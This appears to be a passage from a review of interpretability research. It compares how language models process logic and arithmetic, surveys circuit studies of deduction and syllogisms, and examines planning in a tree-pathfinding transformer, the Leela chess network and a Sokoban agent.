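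remove only the subspace: h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Here h is the residual stream at one token, μ is its average over neutral text, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of U are the chosen directions. The first formula keeps variation along those directions and discards everything else, and the second does the opposite. The researchers adjusted U until the model's predictions with the first formula applied matched those of the intact model. They studied Gemma-4-12B (3,840 residual stream dimensions) and Qwen3-8B (4,096).

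The model had to judge conditional arguments, answering 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. Given the rule "If the cube is little, then it is yellow", it is valid to infer that a little cube is yellow, or that a cube that isn't yellow isn't little. It is invalid to infer that a yellow cube is little, or that a cube that isn't little isn't yellow.

In the middle layers, one dimension was enough for Gemma and two for Qwen. When the researchers kept only this subspace, the models averaged 96% to 99% accuracy on the arguments, but their performance on other tasks collapsed. When they removed only the subspace, accuracy on the arguments fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, but the models could still answer factual questions, remember lists of words and multiply. The effects were similar for arguments with new wording or invented words, so they do not depend on particular vocabulary.

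The multiplication test was easy because it used only one-digit products such as 4 × 9, which a model could have memorised. The researchers left out two-digit products because Qwen got only half of them right even without any intervention. Multiplication accuracy collapsed when they kept only the subspace, which is unsurprising because one or two numbers per token leave little room for operands and products. Removing the subspace left multiplication largely intact, which is a more informative result.

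A subspace this small may contain only the verdict on whether an argument is valid, not the inference that leads to it. Similarly, removing the directions that encode a finished total would ruin addition without showing how the model adds. In Qwen, the evidence suggests that the subspace contains the verdict. The selective subspace is in layer 22, and a probe could already read the argument's validity almost perfectly by layer 21. Within the subspace, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments. Earlier layers needed more dimensions, which would be expected if they represent the rule and the fact before a later layer reduces them to a single verdict.

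The result for Gemma is less clear, because its selective subspace is in layer 21 but validity did not become almost perfectly readable until layer 24. In a two-dimensional version of the subspace, Gemma's activations cluster by form of argument. The subspace might therefore encode whether the second premise concerns the "if" part or the "then" part of the rule, and whether it affirms or denies that part. An argument is valid if its second premise affirms the "if" part or denies the "then" part, so later layers could still need one more step to infer validity from these two facts. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest comparing the subspace with directions that encode known logical variables, which could help settle what it represents.

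The subspace doesn't simply hold the choice between the characters 1 and 2, since many of the other tasks used the same labels and could still be done after it was removed. In the last layer tested in Qwen, however, the subspace did carry the label. Removing it there cut accuracy to zero on factual questions with the answers 1 and 2, but had no effect on the same questions with the answers A and B.

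Kean and Boix-Adsera also tried a deduction task with up to three steps. A prompt might state, among other facts, that all blints are snicks and that Hannah is a blint, then ask whether Hannah is a snick. Both interventions affected performance on this task, but they don't analyse the result. If removing the subspace harms multi-step deduction, the subspace is not specific to judging single conditional arguments. It might carry a more general signal that a conclusion follows from the premises. If keeping only the subspace also harms performance, the task must need other information at that layer. Qwen's result is hard to interpret because the intact model was only 74% accurate, compared with 99% for Gemma.

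The experiment separates logic from simple multiplication at one stage of processing, but the two tasks could still share earlier steps. Kean and Boix-Adsera tested only a logic subspace, so they can't say whether removing an equally small arithmetic subspace would leave logic intact.

### Arithmetic and grammar

Arithmetic and grammar are easier to tell apart. Kisako and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks designed to separate calculation from the appearance of the prompt. Some tasks asked the model to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" in digits or in words, or to spell out the expression without solving it. Others tested grammar and word meaning, such as completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are".

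Each circuit contained the 2.5% of connections with the highest scores. The table shows how well four of them reproduced Qwen3-8B's behaviour on each task, where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the intact model:

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
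| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit for sums written in digits and the one for sums written in words are almost interchangeable, but neither can make a verb agree with its subject. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and language rely on largely separate circuits.

The separation is weaker when language circuits are tested on arithmetic. The agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, but the arithmetic circuit itself scores only 0.60. In Qwen3-1.7B, a circuit for finding the structure of a sentence scored 0.47 on sums, compared with 0.61 for the arithmetic circuit. The spelling circuit's high score is also odd, because spelling out an expression requires no calculation. Kisako and colleagues think the fixed size forced unnecessary connections into the circuit. When they replaced each fixed-size circuit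 with the smallest one that scored above 0.85 on its own task, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks, and the overall division between arithmetic and language remained.

Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure, so a model might use the same parts to analyse them. To test this, researchers asked which term to calculate first in "6 + 2 * 5" and, for short sentences, which word heads the innermost phrase. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sentences scored 0.69 on sentences but 0.18 on expressions, and the circuit for expressions scored 0.57 on expressions but 0.14 on sentences. The model therefore seems to do little of this analysis with shared connections.

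*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* uses a similar method to compare tasks on the form of language, such as choosing the right pronoun, with tasks that use language for another purpose, such as tracking which object is in which box. Its arithmetic results come only from Llama 3 8B, because the other models split numbers into tokens differently. The arithmetic circuit overlapped with the circuits for linguistic form by about 0.09 on average. It did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for any other task, even the greater-than task, in which the model has to name a later year. Two tasks about numbers can therefore use largely different connections.

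Some connections appeared in every circuit. Most ran from one MLP to another, and they spanned all the layers. The researchers call them an "MLP backbone". This backbone might explain why Kisako and colleagues' agreement circuit could partly reproduce arithmetic, although nobody has tested this. Leaving it out removed at least half of each circuit but reduced the median overlap between tasks only from 0.11 to 0.10.

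The ablations by Han and colleagues also support the separation. Overwriting language neurons lowered performance on tasks in other domains by less than half a percentage point. In a free-text sample, Qwen2.5-32B explained why old rubber bands weaken. Disabling its language neurons led to grammatical errors, but the explanation was still correct. Disabling its physical-reasoning neurons instead led to wrong conclusions in grammatical text. This is only one example, and it involved setting 5% of the neurons to zero.

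Neither of the studies that compare whole circuits includes a task on deduction from premises, so they provide little evidence about logic. Their main contribution is to make it less likely that shared neurons only process grammar. If arithmetic and logic do turn out to share parts, probably not all of those parts are for grammar.

### Reused attention heads

Earlier research gave more reason to expect reuse. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same mechanisms for two tasks that look different. In one, the model completes text such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a drink to" with "Bob". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and gives the colour of one of them.

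*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* extended this result to five larger models and added the task about objects in boxes. The circuits for these three tasks had an average overlap of 0.27, more than twice the median for all pairs of tasks. In each task, the model must select one of several items mentioned earlier and repeat it.

Arithmetic also uses attention heads to copy earlier tokens, so that part of its mechanism could plausibly appear in logic. But the arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B did not overlap much with the circuits for these three tasks either. The three tasks may share the heads that select which item to copy. A sum doesn't need those heads because its operands are in fixed positions.

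Han and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, so they could not detect shared attention heads. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) used probes to link individual heads to cognitive functions in several model families. Only a small share of the heads was important for any one function. Removing those heads made the models worse at reasoning, and amplifying their effect improved accuracy. Attention heads may therefore also specialise, but a probe can pick out heads that contain information about a function without computing it.

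### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers group their tasks partly according to ideas about the brain. Han and colleagues put logic next to arithmetic because studies link both to the Multiple Demand network. Kean and Boix-Adsera cite more recent research, led by Kean, that found a separate brain network for abstract formal reasoning. If people handle logic in that network and arithmetic in the Multiple Demand network, then a model that used the same neurons for both would be less like a brain than one that used different neurons. Han and colleagues also caution that nobody has measured people's brain activity during many of their tasks, so some of their groupings are hypotheses.

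For language, how closely models resemble the human brain depends on the measure. The human language network responds about equally to grammar and to the meanings of words. If models had a similar network, their circuits for grammar and word-meaning tasks should overlap heavily. In the five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the median overlap between these language circuits was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between them and the circuits for other tasks. On cross-task faithfulness, however, the language tasks formed a separate group.

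The separation of arithmetic from grammar has a closer parallel in people. Kisako and colleagues describe patients with severe grammatical impairments who could still do nested calculations. But they also cite an experiment in which the way people processed arithmetic expressions affected the way they processed sentences, and vice versa, and they found no clear sign of such an effect in the models.

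Han and colleagues use the resemblance to ask why specialisation develops. They suggest that separate neurons prevent interference, both when a text requires several kinds of reasoning at once and when learning one skill might overwrite another. Their experiments do not test this explanation. Another theory is that specialisation saves energy, since the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy and activating fewer neurons uses less. This would not explain specialisation in language models, because training does not penalise them for using energy.

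### Why the comparisons disagree

Comparing tasks by neuron can give a different result from comparing them by direction, even in the same model. Suppose two neurons are active in both a logic task and a sum. The first adds the vector (1, 1) to the residual stream and the second adds (1, −1), each multiplied by the neuron's activation. If the activations are 1 and 1 in the logic task, the total is (2, 0). If they are 1 and −1 in the sum, the total is (0, 2). The tasks then share both neurons but write in perpendicular directions, so removing the first direction would ruin the logic task and leave the sum intact. A model can therefore have a logic subspace separate from multiplication even if the same neurons serve both tasks.

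Han and colleagues used "neuron" to mean a unit inside an MLP, whereas in the comparison of tasks on linguistic form with other tasks it meant a single coordinate of the output of an attention head or MLP. The neuron-level overlaps in the two studies therefore do not measure the same thing.

The choice of cutoff can matter just as much. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with narrower and wider selections of neurons:

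| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger selections overlap more by chance, but this explains only a small part of the change. Two random selections of 5% would overlap by about 2.6%, far below the 10.2% between domains. The models' strongest neurons seem to be the most specialised by domain, while many weaker ones serve several domains. Naganna and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the same sums in symbols, code and stories, where the strongest neurons were the ones most often shared.

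The weaker neurons also affect behaviour. In Qwen2.5-32B, overwriting the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered performance on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the top 0.1%. Some of that loss may come from disturbing about 88,000 neurons at once. Still, a researcher who looks only at the top 0.1% will find four largely separate systems and miss a good deal of shared machinery that appears in the top 5%.

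The choice between overlap and cross-task faithfulness also affects the results. In the five-model comparison, overlap barely separated the tasks on linguistic form from the others, but cross-task faithfulness did. Its median was 0.11 between two tasks on linguistic form and 0.14 between two other tasks, but only 0.01 to 0.05 between a task on linguistic form and one of the others. Faithfulness is the better measure of whether one circuit can perform another's task, but it depends partly on the circuit's size and can be higher when a circuit leaves out parts that normally work against the right answer.

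Scoring only the first token of an answer can make a circuit appear to transfer between tasks. In Kisako and colleagues' study, circuits for grammar seemed fairly good at deciding which part of an expression to calculate first. They did much worse when the researchers scored the complete answer, such as "2 * 5" rather than just "2".

None of these measures can show that a shared part performs the same computation in both tasks. Showing that requires swapping activations between the tasks in a way that has a predictable result, as Feucht and colleagues did with months and sums. None of the comparisons between arithmetic and logic includes such a swap. It would be harder to design, because a total of 14 has no obvious counterpart in an argument about whether a cube is yellow.

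## Case studies of logical deduction

Researchers can also study deduction by itself and then compare the mechanism they find with the one for arithmetic. Separate studies can show whether the two mechanisms are organised in a similar way, but not that a model uses the same neurons for both tasks. They also reveal more about the individual steps.

### From facts to a truth value

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how models evaluate short logical expressions. One of their prompts is:

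A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

The sign ¬ means "not". B is false, so ¬B is true, which makes C true. If B were also true, C would be false, so changing one word produces a minimal pair.

The researchers generated 20,000 such pairs from 11 rules of propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not". Slightly more than half the problems required an intermediate result. Every problem had two versions, one with the facts before the expression and one with them after. The four models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

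Chen and colleagues analysed a model only on pairs where it answered both versions correctly. With the facts first, the Qwen models did this for about three quarters of the pairs, but Llama and Mistral did it for only 38% and 35%. Random guessing would get both right for a quarter of the pairs, so some of Llama's and Mistral's correct answers were probably luck.

The researchers tested when each part of the prompt matters by overwriting the facts, the expression or the final query ("C is") with average activations, one layer at a time. Overwriting the facts did the most harm in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late layers.

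They then took the version in which B is true and restored single activations from the original prompt. In early layers, restoring the activation at the token that states the truth value moved the answer back towards "True". In middle layers, the last token of the expression had this effect, and in late layers the last token of the prompt did. The late-layer effect is inevitable because the answer comes from the last token. The middle-layer effect is more informative because it suggests that the model gathers the facts at the end of the expression before it answers.

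It is still unclear whether the restored activation contains B, ¬B or C, because changing B changes all three. A partner prompt with "A is False, B is True" would have different facts but the same conclusion, so it could separate the inputs from the result, as Stolfo and colleagues' second experiment did for sums.

The three stages kept their order when the facts came after the expression, although they moved closer together. In these prompts, the Qwen models also showed signs of variable binding, or linking a name to its value. In the middle layers, the effect of patching fell at the truth values and rose at mentions of the variables. Chen and colleagues conclude that attention heads copy each value to a token that refers to its variable. A token can't receive information from later tokens, so the tokens that receive the values must come after the facts, not in the expression. The evidence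 of binding was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

The researchers also sorted the important attention heads into three groups by where they attend:

- Splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between statements.
- Transmission heads gather information within a block of text and carry it to the block's last token.
- Fact-retrieval heads, from the middle layers onwards, look back from the expression or query to the words "True" and "False".

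When the prompt gave the facts first, disabling the eight strongest transmission heads in Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy from 96.6% to 80.4%, while disabling a similar number of unclassified heads had little effect. In Mistral, disabling unclassified heads also lowered accuracy. In Llama, disabling any one group of heads had about the same effect as disabling any other. The division of labour between heads is therefore well supported only in the Qwen models.

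On harder problems, the models depended on the original facts into later layers. Across the eight combinations of model and prompt order, a rule's difficulty correlated with the effect of restoring the truth values in late layers, with an average coefficient of 0.45.

### Finding the rule that applies

In the example about C, the model has only one expression to evaluate. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave models two rules, of which only one was relevant:

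A or B implies C. D implies E. A is true. B is false. D is true. What is the truth value of C?

Given several worked examples in the prompt, the models answered with a short proof that begins "A is true". The researchers studied how a model chooses the first word, A. If the question asks about E instead, the proof should begin with D, so they patched activations between these two versions of the question.

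In Google's Gemma-2-9B, they found four families of attention heads that work roughly in sequence. The table describes one typical head from each:

| Family | Role | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Finds the rule about C | Over 85% on that rule's conclusion |
| Rule-moving | Carries the rule's information to the last token | About half on C in the question |
| Fact-processing | Finds the relevant fact | About 60% on "A is true" |
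| Decision | Selects the first word of the proof | About 80% on A |

Thirteen heads from these families recovered 94% of the model's preference for the right word when the researchers overwrote all the other heads. Leaving out any one family removed most of the effect.

Hong and colleagues also tested the first family by swapping the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. An attention head finds a token by matching a query against each token's key, a vector that works like a label. Inserting the keys from the swapped prompt affected the rule-locating heads most, as expected if they search for the rule.

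Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-27B had the same four families of attention heads. Gemma-2-27B, which also had to solve problems with "and", had additional heads that attended to "and" or "or" and strongly affected the answer. In Gemma-2-9B and Mistral 7B, some heads performed the same function again later in the proof, when the model had to state the rule.

Three-layer transformers trained only on these problems were almost always right, but unlike the pretrained models, they mixed the steps together. A probe could recover part of the answer from their second layer, whereas the pretrained models did little of this computation before they reached the question. A small model trained on one task was therefore a poor guide to how larger models do the same task.

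### Syllogisms and believable content

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) examines how GPT-2 medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The correct answer is C, but B is an easy mistake because "A are B" has already appeared in the text.

Some early heads in the circuit raise the score of B by continuing the earlier phrase. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises, and a head in layer 11 uses this information to lower its score. Later heads carry C to the last token. Kim and colleagues point out that this process differs from how a trained person would apply a rule of inference.

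The same circuit worked when the researchers replaced letters with numbers or wrote "Each A is B". They also tested all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid whatever their terms refer to. GPT-2 medium's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which accuracy was at least 60%. They found a similar pattern of suppression in several other models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, although in the Qwen models the suppression occurred at the last token instead of an earlier one.

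With real words, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were believable. It could not restore performance on arguments such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond. Therefore, all pilots are". The subject, here "pilots", should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond". Changing it made little difference with letters, but with real words it reduced the correct answer's lead by 0.66 logits on average, with wide variation. Heads outside the circuit probably add associations between the words.

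Newer and larger models also show this kind of bias. Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) found in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* that the larger PaLM 2 models were more logical than people, but the order of the terms still influenced them, even though it is logically irrelevant. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the 14 models tested did better when the logical answer was also believable. Both studies tested behaviour, so they don't show whether the newer models have the circuit found in GPT-2.

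Bare sums largely avoid this problem, but a logic mechanism has to work despite what the model has learned about the world.

### Symbols and binding

A model that reasons by form has to represent a word's role separately from the word itself. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) looked for such representations in Llama 3 70B. The words in the task are arbitrary but follow the pattern ABA, so after "cat dog cat", "pen sky pen" and "oak tin", the model should continue with "oak". The model has to infer a pattern from examples rather than deduce a conclusion from premises, but both require it to ignore what the words mean.

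Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention heads:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words in each example and mark the third one as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, use these marks to predict that the next word should be an A.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example, here "oak".

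To separate roles from words, the researchers compared examples like "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat", where the final "cat" has role A in the first and role B in the second. Patching the abstraction heads at that word pushed the model from "oak" towards "tin", as expected if those heads carry the role. Removing any of the three kinds of heads quickly destroyed performance.

The outputs of the first two kinds of heads still contained some information about the particular words, so the representations were not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why content affects models' reasoning. Kim and colleagues' results fit that idea, although they come from a different model and task.

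Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch, shifted the activations at the third word from the ABA average to the ABB average, and counted how often the answer switched to match. In transformers trained on at least 500 different words, the answer switched almost every time. Transformers trained on 100 words also solved new problems, but their answers switched only 5% of the time, so they were probably using statistical shortcuts. With much longer training, they developed the abstract representation too. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the switching rate to 95%, even with 100 words.

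These small transformers had abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They applied the pattern by rotating the directions that store the two query words, so that the correct word reached the output. This rotation moves words between directions, unlike the Clock algorithm, which represents numbers as angles.

A network without attention also switched every time. It did equally well on a binding task in which "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" should lead to "tall". Feng and Steinhardt had earlier proposed that language models bind such pairs by attaching the same internal label to "Bob" and "tall", then retrieve the attribute with the matching label when the name appears again. Li and Webb found evidence of these labels in both kinds of network.

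Attention is therefore not necessary for binding, but the attention-free network received the whole prompt at once, with every word in a fixed place. In a transformer, an MLP can't link "Bob" to "tall" until attention has brought information about both words to the same position.

Arithmetic requires binding when it contains variables, like the letters in Exoo and colleagues' problems. Binding is thus one mechanism that arithmetic and logic could plausibly share, but ordinary sums such as 44 + 22 don't require it.

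### Logic in different wording

If a model represents the form of an argument, some of that representation should stay the same when the wording changes. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) tested this in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They expressed 18 reasoning concepts, including four from arithmetic and four from logic, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps.

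The researchers averaged each concept's activations over all formats and found the ten directions along which these averages differed most. The full activations grouped mainly by format, but in these ten directions they grouped by concept. A probe trained on one format identified the concept in a different format 53% to 72% of the time, compared with less than 6% by chance.

The patching experiment is less convincing. Replacing only the ten directions with values from another format preserved 90% to 96% of the model's ten likeliest next tokens. But replacing ten random directions preserved about 99%, so a high score can mean the patch had little effect.

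The prompts also contained their conclusions, as in "It rains. Therefore the ground is wet", so the model could recognise a kind of argument without drawing the inference. The code in the Python version of this argument includes the rule's name, modus ponens. The ten directions also don't show that arithmetic and logic share a mechanism, because Yuan and Su chose them to tell the concepts apart.

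When English activations replaced the entire activation at the last token, they were much more compatible with mathematical notation than with code. They preserved 65% to 73% of the most likely tokens in mathematical prompts but only 16% to 22% in code.

Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, offer better evidence that shared directions affect reasoning. They found directions along which a model's activations for a proof in words correlate with its activations for the same proof in symbols. Amplifying these directions while the model wrote out its reasoning raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 percentage points across five models and four sets of logic problems. However, the paired proofs share subject matter as well as logic, and they found that the directions encode both.

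*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) found that the position of a model's activations mostly reflected topic and language, while the way they changed from one step to the next reflected logical form. Like the logic subspace that Kean and Boix-Adsera found, these results suggest that models represent some logical structure separately from vocabulary, but reveal little about how models compute with it.

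### Attention and MLPs in the two domains

In both arithmetic and logic, a few attention heads move most of the information from earlier tokens to the position where the model answers. In logic, these heads must also select which information to move, as Hong and colleagues' rule-locating heads do when they find the rule about C wherever it appears. The idea that attention only moves information therefore doesn't carry over from arithmetic to this kind of deduction.

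Late MLPs appear to differ even more between arithmetic and logical deduction. They compute the answer to a sum, but patching them had little effect in Hong and colleagues' deduction experiment. Most scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the full effect.

The difference may come from the answers the researchers asked for. An attention head can copy the first word of the proof, A, from the prompt, but the answer to a sum usually isn't there. Late MLPs also mattered much less in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments when the model only had to repeat a number, so copying may make MLPs look unimportant in any domain. The test of the 13 heads doesn't rule out a role for MLPs, because it overwrote only attention heads. Nikankin and colleagues' circuit for addition likewise kept all the MLPs.

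In Chen and colleagues' problems, the model has to work out a truth value, and the MLPs do matter. Overwriting only the MLPs' output produced the same sequence of facts, expression and query as overwriting only attention's output. The researchers could tell when the MLPs were important but not what they computed. The MLPs might apply "not" and "or", or they might only help to represent the facts.

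Other studies of logic looked mainly at attention. Kim and colleagues traced heads and the residual stream. Yang and colleagues patched individual heads, but not individual MLPs. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied deductions that models write out step by step and found specialised heads for choosing premises and rules. They deliberately left out MLPs, partly because earlier work treats MLPs as a store of facts and partly because of Hong and colleagues' result, which concerned one kind of answer.

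It is therefore too early to say that logic relies on attention and arithmetic on MLPs. The division is more likely by operation, with attention finding and binding statements and MLPs helping to produce results that the prompt doesn't contain. Logic problems with several rules require more finding and binding, while bare sums depend more on producing new results. A fairer comparison would patch both attention and MLPs on sums with irrelevant numbers and on deductions with their facts in fixed places.

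### Narrow rules in logic

Some evidence suggests that models also use narrow heuristics in logic. GPT-2 medium suppresses repeated terms, which gives the right answer, C, after "All A are B. All B are C". The same suppression could also favour C after "All A are B. All C are B", where C doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues tested only valid forms, so their results don't show whether the model makes this mistake.

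The uneven accuracy in Chen and colleagues' results is also hard to reconcile with a general procedure. When the facts came first, Qwen3-14B solved all the problems based on "¬A or ¬B" and 98% of those based on "A and B", but only 54% of those based on "A and ¬A". A model that could reliably apply "not" and "and" should solve all three. However, these figures combine one-step and two-step problems, and accuracy alone doesn't show the mechanism.

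The attention heads that Yang and colleagues found work with arbitrary words, which is evidence for abstract roles rather than shortcuts. Li and Webb's results suggest that a network can move from shortcuts to abstract roles during training, so a pretrained model may well contain both.

None of these circuit studies sorted MLP neurons by the inputs that activate them, as Nikankin and colleagues did for sums. That method would need some adaptation for logic, because two truth values have only four combinations. The two operands of a sum have hundreds of thousands, so a rule that covers a few of them is easy to recognise as narrow. Suppose a model answers "True" by default and has one neuron that favours "False" when A and B are both true. This neuron would cover only one combination, but together with the default it would be enough to evaluate "¬A or ¬B" correctly in all four cases. Researchers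 would therefore have to test whether it also helps when the model evaluates other expressions, or the same one in words.

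## Case studies of planning and search

A model can evaluate "¬A or ¬B" using only what the prompt contains. When it plans, by contrast, it chooses its current step because of a future step that it represents internally. A chess player who gives up a knight because this allows checkmate on the next move is planning, while one who attacks two pieces at once whenever the board allows it may just have a good habit.

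A probe can predict a model's future outputs even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, although counting in twos requires no planning. They therefore set two causal conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a future word makes the model produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to that word. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin early on, but "is" would be the likely next word anyway, so the model would meet only the first condition.

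*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a related test for networks that play games. To pass, a network must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. The most telling experiments change the future that the network represents and check whether its present step changes to match.

### Paths through a tree

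In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths in trees of 16 numbered points. The prompt lists the tree's connections, then a goal and the starting point, or root. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, and it did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that were not in its training data.

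The difficulty is that nothing near a fork shows which branch leads to the goal. Suppose that point 1 leads to 4 and 5, and that the right path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9. The network works backwards from 9:

- In layer 1, attention attaches each point's parent to it and copies the goal, 9, to the last token.
- In layer 2, an attention head finds the connection that ends in 9 and copies its parent, 7.
- In layer 3, the next head does the same for 7 and finds 4, which is one step from the root.

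To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same point at that height above the goal. If the layer 3 head carries only the fact that point 4 lies two steps above the goal, the swap should not reduce performance. The network kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five steps, the longest that the remaining five layers can trace.

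On longer paths, the network also climbs from several other points at once. It stores these partial paths at tokens it no longer uses for anything else, then joins them. Overwriting those tokens made no difference on paths of up to four steps but clearly mattered on paths of more than five. As a fallback, the network also favours next points that aren't dead ends.

The network's next step depends on the goal, but it never has to compare routes because a tree has only one path between any two points. Its method is close to deduction, since "4 leads to 7" could also be read as "4 implies 7". Brinkmann and colleagues caution that language models trained on ordinary text may solve the task differently.

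### Look-ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program whose network was built to play well, not to be easy to explain. Leela normally searches through possible moves, but the researchers used only its neural network, a 15-layer transformer that picks a move in a single pass. The transformer's input sequence has one position for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model's has one for each token.

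"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studies the chess network Leela on puzzles chosen to require more than learned habits. Starting from 900,000 puzzles, the researchers removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move.

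For each puzzle, the researchers made a second position by changing one detail, chosen to strongly affect Leela's preferred move but hardly affect the weaker network's. Then they patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55.

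One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting all the head's other weights to zero. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. Blocking those heads from carrying information away from the third move's landing square, so that the network could not compute what the piece would do there, lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

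A probe also identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. But the choice of puzzles favoured sacrifices. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

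Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that Leela considers several possible sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in Leela, so the network may not act on what it finds by looking ahead.

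### Plans that change in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its activations back into itself, so it can keep working on a plan from one move to the next.

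The researchers trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first extended a short route, then abandoned it for a longer one when the short one turned out to be blocked.

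Bush and colleagues tested whether the network follows these routes, using levels with a short and a long way to the same result. They altered the activations to mark the short way as unused and the start of the long way as planned. Depending on the layer, the network then took the long way in 90% to 99% of cases when the choice concerned the player's own path, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned a box. Random changes of similar size also had this effect up to a third of the time, so the 56% result is weaker evidence than it looks.

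The plans also improved with time, whereas a fixed response to the current board would not. When the network had to wait five moves before acting, the routes read by the probes became more accurate predictions of its later moves. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time at about the point when the probes could reliably read its plans.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained much of how such a network builds its plans. They found that it stores them in channels, which are grids of activations with one value per square. A high value in a "right" channel means a box on that square will move right. Clearing what 59 of these path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

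The network applies the same small sets of weights at every square to extend a path one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for this suppression, both routes remained active. Using their account of the network, they also strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which let it solve a 40 × 40 level even though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

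### The planned rabbit

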